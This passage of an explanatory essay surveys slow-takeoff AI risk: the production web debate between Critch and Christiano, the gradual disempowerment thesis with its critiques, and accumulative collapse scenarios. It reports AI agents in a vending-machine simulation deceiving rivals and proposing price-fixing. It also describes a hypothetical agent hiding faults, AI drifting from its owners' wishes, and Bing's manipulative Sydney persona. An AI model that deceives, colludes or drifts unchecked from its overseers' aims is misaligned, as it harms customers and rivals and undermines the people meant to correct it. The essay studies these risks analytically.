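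He thinks such a process can run at any speed. In his fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days and begin covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. He adds that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances than a fast one. A participant in the discussion of the story argued that a slower takeoff reduces the danger from many competing actors, but by less than it reduces the danger from a single rogue AI. If the participant is right, competition would be the main source of risk in a slow takeoff, even though the total risk would be lower.

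The same participant pointed out that the slow stories only work if people pass up many opportunities to coordinate and shut the systems down. Another critic objected that Critch's companies adopt every efficient change almost at once, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can turn against automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a selfish reason for companies to be slow. As AI makes work cheap, the ability to check the work and pay for the mistakes becomes scarce, so a company should automate only as fast as it can trust the results. This protects the public when the company pays for its own mistakes, but much less when the damage falls on other people or builds up over years across a whole network, as in Critch's story. Seeing the damage may not stop companies either. In the formal model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies automate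 more than is good for them as a group even though all of them can see the lost wages and spending that result.

### Would an aligned company let this happen?

Critch's most disputed claim is that the production web could arise even if each AI system served its own company fairly well. Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. He argued that an aligned company would automate and trade as efficiently as its rivals, but its shareholders would decide what to do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them for its shareholders as other companies worked to secure electricity for their machines. If competition was pushing every company towards disaster, an aligned AI chief executive could explain this to the board and ask for help in reaching an agreement.

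Critch replied that by then the board would have told the AI not to stop for such conversations. At first the board meets regularly with the AI to check that its decisions are what the board wants, but these meetings slow the company down. In the broadband example, a board that takes three days to approve each cable purchase might lose the deal to a rival whose AI agrees terms in an hour. So the board reviews only the largest purchases, and later just reads a monthly summary. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

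Christiano considered an AI misaligned if it kept its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really wanted, or refused to return their money unless they checked on it every day. He saw these as exactly the kind of fault that alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned that nearly perfect alignment is still not perfect. If an AI preserved 99.99% of what its owners cared about at each step, and the losses compounded, it would preserve about 37% after 10,000 steps and practically nothing after a million. A well-aligned AI could avoid this compounding by noticing and correcting its own drift, but Critch doubted that systems would reliably do so.

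Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of check. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, a board that skips the check is giving up an easy precaution under competitive pressure, as Critch says. If a check needs a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start, and Christiano's diagnosis fits better.

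They also disagreed about how much a company would gain by neglecting people. Christiano thinks it would gain very little. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of total wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is smaller. The owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, which leaves them with 69% of their original share. Competition this weak would take a very long time to eliminate owners who care about people.

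Critch agreed that looking after people takes few resources in the long run, but he thought that small advantages could decide the early stages. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about growth gains influence too gradually to alarm anyone. That culture pulls ahead, and the other copies the group's methods to keep up. Critch also thought that people with simple goals, such as growth, can cooperate more easily than people with complicated ones.

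Christiano asked what this cooperation would involve. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose to an American rival that sold it, and selling it would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies that still served their shareholders could make the same deal, so the deal doesn't explain why companies that neglect people would win.

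Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the failure to bargain would last. If each AI is aligned with its own user, the users can ask their AI systems to design better ways to cooperate. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if each saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. Kosoy thought the question needed more research, but she found it plausible that aligning each AI with its user would solve much of the cooperation problem.

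Shulman made a similar argument about governments. A few states control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie, these states would learn they were heading for disaster while they were still few enough to negotiate a deal and strong enough to enforce it. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of two or more cultures racing each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

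The bargain Kosoy and Shulman offer as a solution works only if people ask for it before they give up the power to enforce it, and if each side can check that the other's AI will honour the agreement. Another participant described a scenario in which leaders let AI systems run their military strategy because the systems are excellent at everything else. The systems are poor at bargaining, sincerely recommend automatic threats, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman answered that AI powerful enough to get such a role should be able to foresee the danger.

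Critch therefore has to assume that AI drifts when nobody checks it, that small competitive advantages add up before governments notice, and that rivals fail to reach an agreement even with excellent advice. Christiano has to assume that alignment lasts without constant supervision, that caring for people continues to take few resources, and that owners listen when their AI warns them. Christiano's assumptions are demanding, but they describe what he thinks alignment research should achieve, so he would say that a world where they failed had not solved alignment.

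Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, thought that fixing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the production web implausible, and Critch agreed. Much of the remaining disagreement was about where new researchers would do more good. Christiano thinks work on alignment is the easiest way to make progress, while Critch expects companies to fund that work anyway and worries that too few people study bargaining between AI-run organisations.

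### Experiments with AI teams and rivals

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test what happens when AI agents work together or compete. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studies teams of agents that pursue a business goal and were not designed to get around the models' safety training. It finds that the teams are more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

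One explanation, from *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), is that each agent respects the limits of its own role, so none looks after the safety of the whole system. In the broadband company, a billing agent might see that the repair agent is hiding faults and do nothing because repairs are not its job. Agents do better when they know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to act on them. The problem supports Critch's view, since agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a group. The remedy is closer to Christiano's view, because it changes what the agents know and may do. It would be harder to apply between rival companies, where no agent has authority over the other side.

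In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed simulations in which AI agents ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. Each agent started with $500 and was scored on its own profit. It was instructed to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty or price-fixing. Across 20 simulations with 13 leading models, the agents sent one another 2,583 emails. An AI judge, with automatic checks against the simulation's records, classed 12.6% as misaligned.

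Most of these emails contained false statements. Some proposed fixing prices, including one in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a rival charge $3.00 for water. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email, and also rose when stock was low. More capable models were neither more honest nor more inclined to exploit weaker ones.

These agents pursued profit for their owners at the expense of rivals and customers, as Critch would expect. But he also predicts that the owners eventually lose control, which the simulation did not test. The price-fixing also complicates Kosoy's hope, because AI agents that are good at bargaining may bargain for their owners against everyone else. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) shows a failure that does not require dishonesty. Agents draw on a shared energy reserve to meet their own needs, and withdrawals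 that make sense for each agent can deplete the reserve for the whole group.

None of this settles the dispute, because the researchers could not start with AI that Christiano would call aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, concedes that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Christiano could say that the experiments found ordinary misalignment that only became visible when the agents interacted. Critch could answer that companies will deploy imperfect systems like these, regardless of how a perfectly aligned system would behave.

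Competition might even help if the AIs are misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows mathematically how a person could get the benefit of one perfectly aligned AI by consulting several such AIs. For example, a doctor might consult AI advisers from drug companies, each favouring its own company's drugs. If every company takes part, the biases can cancel out, so that the average of the advisers' goals matches the doctor's. But if every adviser also favoured prescribing more drugs, adding another would not remove that bias. The companies in Critch's production web similarly share a bias towards more production.

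## Could people lose influence over society without any AI takeover?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether companies run by well-aligned AI could still lead people into disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their term for the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI systems conspire to take power.

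They make six claims:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly by steering them on purpose and partly by doing the work that the systems depend on.
3. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of their ability to steer as well as the protection that came from being needed.
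4. Markets and governments already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

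Historical evidence reasonably supports the first two claims. The later ones are mostly predictions about a kind of society that has never existed. A reader could also accept the first five claims and still reject the sixth.

### Steering an institution and being needed by it

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit control" to mean deliberate steering, as when people vote, strike, boycott a company or choose a product because they approve of how it was made. People also have "implicit control" because institutions can't run without them and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

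If a government closes village schools to save money, parents can vote it out, which is explicit control. Even a government that holds no elections might hesitate to close them, because in fifteen years it will need engineers, taxpayers and soldiers who can read. This second kind of pressure can work without anyone organising it or even noticing it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after their autocratic governments had spent two generations investing in education and the rule of law.

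Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Even the worst governments needed people to grow food and staff the police, which limited what they could do and helped bring some of them down. If machines do the engineering, generate the tax revenue and guard the border, the government no longer needs the village school's pupils as future engineers, taxpayers or soldiers, and parents can protect the school only with their votes.

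### Wages and ownership

People earn money mainly by working, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may outperform people at nearly all mental work and leave them no other jobs to move into. Wages would then disappear, along with the spending they pay for. AI systems would also make more business decisions, such as whom to hire and which supplier to use.

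Companies have several reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that waits for human approval loses business to faster rivals, as in Critch's production web. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also have to follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance that have few equivalents for AI. Expectations alone can speed up the shift. Students who think AI will soon do all translation won't train as translators, so a few years later companies find fewer translators and have more reason to use AI.

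The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct spending worth 90 and AI systems direct spending worth 10, and that people's spending grows by 3% a year and AI's by 30%. After ten years people are a third richer, but they direct less than half of all spending. After twenty years they are 80% richer and direct about 8% of it. Their spending rises throughout, so no ordinary recession would warn them that their share is shrinking.

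Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people can no longer reliably meet basic needs. AI companies might outbid farmers for land and households for electricity. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, questions how AI systems would get money of their own to spend. By default, people own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push the wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't force anyone to give money to an AI, since an investor can let one trade all day without supervision and still own the profits.

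This is a gap in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and they cite an essay by Beren Millidge on why owning capital may not preserve power. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example shows power moving from some people to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ownership could also become a formality if AI systems made every decision and served their owners slightly badly.

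According to the critique, without that kind of misalignment, wealth would end up with a small number of people. Someone who owns no shares may not care much whether a machine or a billionaire has replaced them. But whether any humans are still in charge matters when judging if the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They think of ideas as competing to spread. Some spread because they are useful and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all of them have needed people to carry them. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be. A movement that persuaded farmers to stop growing food, for example, would die out when its followers starved. AI could remove this limit, because AI systems can write, recommend and repeat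 ideas without any human believing them.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, though they acknowledge that the harm was small. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered the story, and the text ended up in the data that companies use to train later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, but the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone planning it.

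Individuals have their own reasons to let AI into their culture. An AI companion is available at any hour and never loses patience, and AI can tailor a story to one reader at almost no cost. Once most of someone's friends use AI to follow the news and talk to each other, avoiding it becomes lonely. People have had decades to grow wary of spam and addictive social media, but very little time to get used to convincing fake videos or artificial romantic partners.

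In the relative version, human culture could flourish and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute version, people can't follow the culture around them or are harmed by it. For example, AI-generated propaganda might recruit them to causes they barely understand.

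*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still decide what sells. It also argues that people who spend their lives on addictive content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. This is plausible for harms that show up quickly, like a ruined career, but less so if AI can try new kinds of persuasion faster than people can see the effects of the last. The reply also assumes that people will still have most of the money, so it fails if the argument about ownership fails.

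### A government that needs fewer people

Citizens have some influence over a state because they pay its taxes, serve as its soldiers and police, and write and apply its laws. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a coup. A clerk can use common sense where the law is too rigid. If AI supplied the revenue, surveillance, weapons and legal decisions, a government could function without much cooperation from the public.

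Governments would have strong incentives to replace people with AI. A country that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI administrators work around the clock, and if they stay under control, they don't take bribes or build a following. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look good, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the scenario of absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

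Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these systems will keep each other in check, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments. The first is that the same connections can carry harmful influence, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. The second is that companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to adopt AI at the same time, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* argues that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail in different ways. If ministries, newspapers and banks all rely on the same few models, they could make the same mistake at once.

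Their third reason is that using one system to repair another can shift the burden without removing it. They apply this to redistribution. In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, workers earn 60 and pay 20 in tax, which leaves them 40 to live on. The owners of companies and property earn 40 and pay 10. Two thirds of the government's revenue therefore comes from workers.

AI then takes over all the work, and national income triples to 300, all of it profit. The government taxes profits at 50%, keeps 30 to run itself as before, and divides the other 120 among the former workers. They now have three times as much to live on, so redistribution has more than made up for their lost wages.

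Before the change, a general strike would have cost the government at least two thirds of its revenue. Afterwards nobody has a job to strike from, and the government could halve its payments to citizens without losing any revenue. Citizens have lost their economic leverage over the state and now depend on it for their entire income. They can still vote, and a government that halved the payments would presumably lose the next election, but citizens now have to rely on elections without the added pressure of taxes and strikes. Giving them shares in the AI companies would help, since the money would no longer pass through the treasury, but they would still rely on the state's courts to enforce their ownership.

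The other obvious fixes have similar drawbacks. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more responsive, but also more vulnerable if AI-driven culture has already changed what voters want.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues support this reasoning with the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. People who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

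Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* tested a "rentier effect" as one of three possible explanations for why it might. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed later research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy, in data that Andersen and Ross describe as covering 1800 to 2006. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with each other. If oil-rich countries also differ from the rest in some lasting way, such as how their borders or institutions came about, a comparison can blame oil for the effects of that difference. The published version (2011) calls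 this the most serious source of bias. To avoid it, Haber and Menaldo looked at how each country changed as its dependence on resources rose or fell.

Later results depend heavily on what researchers measure and what they control for. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of an oil curse when they did not account for whether a country already had institutions that promote democracy. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* argues that most studies don't measure the easy money that supposedly causes the curse. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, come closer to the mechanism that matters for AI because they use better data on where governments get their revenue, and they find support for a curse.

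Some individual countries are also exceptions to the pattern. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts. Timor-Leste has built a stable democracy despite being one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world.

The comparison moderately supports the idea that a government with its own income can more easily stay undemocratic. It gives much less support to the idea that an established democracy will decay once AI companies pay most of its taxes. *Position (2026)*, which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The evidence about existing institutions fits that advice, since countries may cope better with new wealth if they already have good rules when it arrives.

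Citizens could have even less leverage in a state funded by AI than in one funded by oil, because an oil state still needs human police and civil servants and an AI state might not. However, AI profits go first to companies, whose owners can lobby, sue or move abroad, so a government that lives on those profits would still depend on those owners. This again suggests that power would become concentrated in a few people before humans lost it altogether.

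### Would good advice prevent it?

Shulman argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would see the production web coming while they could still agree to stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same argument to the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies, who would have strong selfish reasons to ask whether their current course will cost them their power. It accepts that a whole population could lose its influence to these people, but guesses that everyone, including them, losing influence even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

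According to the critique, a gradual problem also leaves time to study it and respond, with millions of AI systems helping to improve alignment in the meantime. Either these systems are good enough to keep making AI more trustworthy, or they are bad enough that the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay between these two conditions for years, which may not be stable.

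Defenders of the original argument have answered with an imaginary contest between two teams. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but requires that its human members stay in charge. The first team should win because its AI has one fewer constraint. But the second team might do almost as well and survive comfortably in second place, and members of the first team may not want power that they can't use themselves. The contest supports the argument only if keeping people in charge is a large handicap, and nobody has shown how large it would be. Christiano's estimates for companies suggested that looking after people would cost their owners little.

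Good advice may also have costs for the person who relies on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel (2026)* studies this mathematically. It measures a person's loss roughly as follows:

loss = (what the person could have achieved alone at the start) − (what they can expect to achieve after following the adviser for some time)

The model measures both amounts by the goals the person started with. Suppose someone could have reached 80 alone. If they can expect only 60 after years of advice, the loss is 20. A benevolent adviser that leaves them at 95 counts as having made them better off. But the adviser's influence can grow through the relationship itself, and under the model's assumptions this growth reduces what the person can secure without relying on the advice. A fixed outside limit on the adviser's influence also limits this part of the loss. The model shows how advice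 could weaken someone, but it contains no evidence of how often real advisers do this. It also leaves out cases where advice changes what the person wants.

That missing case plays a large part in the strongest version of gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* constructs this version and finds it more convincing than expected. In the scenario, several rival blocs contain about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who profit from letting AI pursue its own projects adopt beliefs that justify it, and some decide that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Honest advisers exist, but most people don't choose them. The scenario requires AI that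 is somewhat misaligned and a public that prefers it that way, but it doesn't require any AI to seek power.

### When is lost influence a catastrophe?

Losing influence may not leave people worse off. Commenting on Kulveit's 2025 post of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. Humans could live off their property and trade with AI systems, much as retired people live off their savings, and the AI systems might also have interests that deserve respect.

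Barnett and Millidge both use the aristocracy as an example, and both may be right. Aristocrats lost power despite owning property, and the loss did not ruin them. But they lost it to people who needed the same food and air as they did and wanted courts that protected property. Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if AI systems earned higher returns on their capital than humans did, since the AI systems might eventually own nearly all capital.

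*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they permanently lose it. A city may depend completely on its water company and still be able to replace the managers. Dependence becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and says that not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because such AI could be wiser and less selfish than human leaders and give people more of what they want.

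Kulveit and colleagues hold that people who live comfortably but can no longer direct resources towards their own ends have still suffered an enormous loss of potential. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how much of the value of the future lies in people choosing it. That judgment matters much less in the absolute version, where people go hungry. But more has to go wrong for the absolute version to happen. Among other things, ownership, taxation and law must fail to secure people even a small share of a very rich economy.

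### Would people put up with it?

People who are losing their jobs and political influence may resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this possibility is the main omission in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and in a related one about accumulating harms. Both scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but none that slows it down. He thinks they treat society as passive while technology determines the outcome.

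Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 campaign by Hollywood writers for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also lists political instability as a possible consequence of mass unemployment from AI.

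Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and worldwide, because countries differ. He expects the European Union's labour protections and social security to soften the shock, while China's government can control both the use of AI and what people say about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Fear of powerful AI could even change politics before such AI exists, and so prevent it. He calls a break of this kind a "social singularity".

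Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss ways to slow the process, including taxes on AI, compulsory human oversight and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. But they present these as policies that someone should adopt, and he is right that they say little about threatened people forcing governments to adopt them. His objection makes a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment seem less likely.

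Jedlička's critique doesn't refute the central mechanism, however. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios needed them to write scripts, and a strike like theirs loses force once AI can do the job. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers and governments still rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to make later revolts harder, a point Jedlička thinks they mention only in passing.

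Differences between countries may not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a cautious country grows more slowly, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

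### What labour and adoption data can show

If AI were already replacing people throughout the economy, labour's share of national income should be falling. In the United States, that share was about 60% in data that Kulveit and colleagues collected in late 2024, before AI systems could finish a week's work. The figure shows that AI had not replaced people on a national scale by then, but we can infer little from it about whether AI will.

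Rising wages would not show that people will keep their influence, because wages could rise in the same way before a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Suppose building a house takes ten equal tasks. When AI does three of them, builders can concentrate on the other seven and finish more houses, so each builder's work is worth more. When AI does nine, all the builders compete for the one task left, and their pay falls.

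Employment figures for particular jobs are also hard to interpret. If companies hire fewer young programmers, the cause may be AI, high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. Comparing young programmers with workers whose jobs AI can't do helps separate these causes, but even a clear result would measure job losses, not loss of influence. Politically, the true cause may matter less than what people believe it to be. Jedlička notes that the public's view of who or what is responsible for lay-offs can drive resistance even if that view is wrong.

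Surveys of AI adoption are also hard to interpret. A law firm that uses AI to tidy up letters and an importer that lets AI choose its suppliers would both say they use AI, but only the importer has handed over a decision. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital.

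Records of how people use chatbots give more direct evidence about their decisions. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI and notes that following an AI's advice is not necessarily a problem. Someone who lets AI plan a train journey has probably lost nothing. The problem arises when people come away with a distorted picture of reality, or make judgments and take actions that don't reflect their own values. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that such cases could add up to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI produce work that conflicts with human values and still outcompete people working alone. To test that, researchers would have to track what the teams do after the conversation ends and check whether those that drift furthest from their members' values also win the most business.

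## Can many smaller AI harms add up to a collapse?

In gradual disempowerment scenarios, people lose influence while the economy keeps working. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow danger, in which society becomes more fragile for years and then collapses.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and eliminates people because they might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Such a collapse doesn't require a fast takeoff, or any single AI system that could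 defeat humanity.

The disruptions are harms that people usually treat as social or ethical problems, such as disinformation, job losses and invasions of privacy. Kasirzadeh notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, has distinguished his worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the two sets of worries overlap. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial but the total may do irreversible damage.

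### From a small fault to a sudden failure

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to divide the process into four stages. If several power companies use the same AI model to forecast electricity demand, the initial disturbance could be a faulty update that makes the forecasts slightly too low. The fault would then spread through connected systems, as the companies schedule too little generation and trading software sets the price too low.

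The next stage is amplification, which can happen in two ways. In an error cascade, other systems build on the flawed output, so factory software responds to low electricity prices by scheduling extra production. In a feedback loop, the effects return to the system that made the original error. The extra production raises demand, which makes the next forecast even more wrong. The last stage is an abrupt transition at a threshold. For example, one power line overloads and shuts down, its load moves to neighbouring lines, and they overload too.

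Chin connects failures like this to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended.

A blackout is far less serious than the collapse of civilisation, but Kasirzadeh applies the same four stages to the economy, politics and the military together. She adds that each disruption may leave society less able to correct the next. She allows for partial recoveries, but in her account the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

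### The 2040 scenario

Her illustration is a "perfect storm" in 2040, built from five problems:

- Manipulation: AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as people respond, until reasonable public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real documents or messages from fakes.
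- Surveillance and lost trust: democracies adopt monitoring methods once associated with authoritarian states.
- Economic instability: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.
- Lost rights: people who expect AI to be watching them stop expressing dissent, and automated profiling treats some groups unfairly.

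Some of these problems make themselves worse. When citizens resist surveillance, governments watch them more closely, and people who have been fooled by propaganda once become easier to fool again. Other problems make it harder to resist a different one. For example, people who are afraid to speak can't easily object to losing their rights.

In the scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI manipulation had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks then make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

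The scenario is less gradual than it appears. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but she chooses a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Most of the interaction between the five problems also happens after the power fails, and the pathogens play no part in the collapse. To show that accumulated harms caused the collapse, she would need to explain why society could have survived the same attack in, say, 2025. The years of distrust and economic division are a plausible explanation, but we can't tell from the scenario how much difference they made.

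### A model of resilience

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A society starts with 100 points of resilience, the maximum. Each shock removes 12 points, and the society recovers a fixed number of points between one year's shocks and the next. If resilience drops below 20, the society collapses.

| Recovery per year | Shocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
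| 15 points | One a year | Returns to 100 every year |
| 10 points | One a year | Collapses at the 36th shock |
| 4 points | One a year | Collapses at the 10th shock |
| 15 points | Seven at once | Falls to 16 and collapses |
| 10 points | One a year for 20 years, then four at once | Falls from 60 to 12 and collapses |

With a recovery of 15 points, the society can survive one shock a year forever, but seven of the same shocks at once destroy it, so the number of harms is a poor measure of the danger. The last row is a simple example of the accumulative hypothesis. Its four simultaneous shocks would have left a fresh society with 52 points, but they destroy one that has spent twenty years recovering slightly too slowly.

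The hypothesis therefore depends on damage accumulating faster than society repairs it. Courts, newspapers, engineers and voters all repair some of the damage, and may do so faster when people notice a harm. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes little of this repair, and Jedlička similarly objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kasirzadeh does acknowledge uncertainty about how the feedback loops would interact and which interventions would keep society safe.

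### Thresholds nobody has measured

Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work. She considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, and answers that the world is complex and that admitting this helps researchers look for early warning signs. But without thresholds or recovery rates, nobody can tell whether the world is more like the first row of the table or the third. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't show how probable either is.

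The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, gives financial crises as a real example of this kind of risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. The system absorbed shocks until reserves were too low, and then failed.

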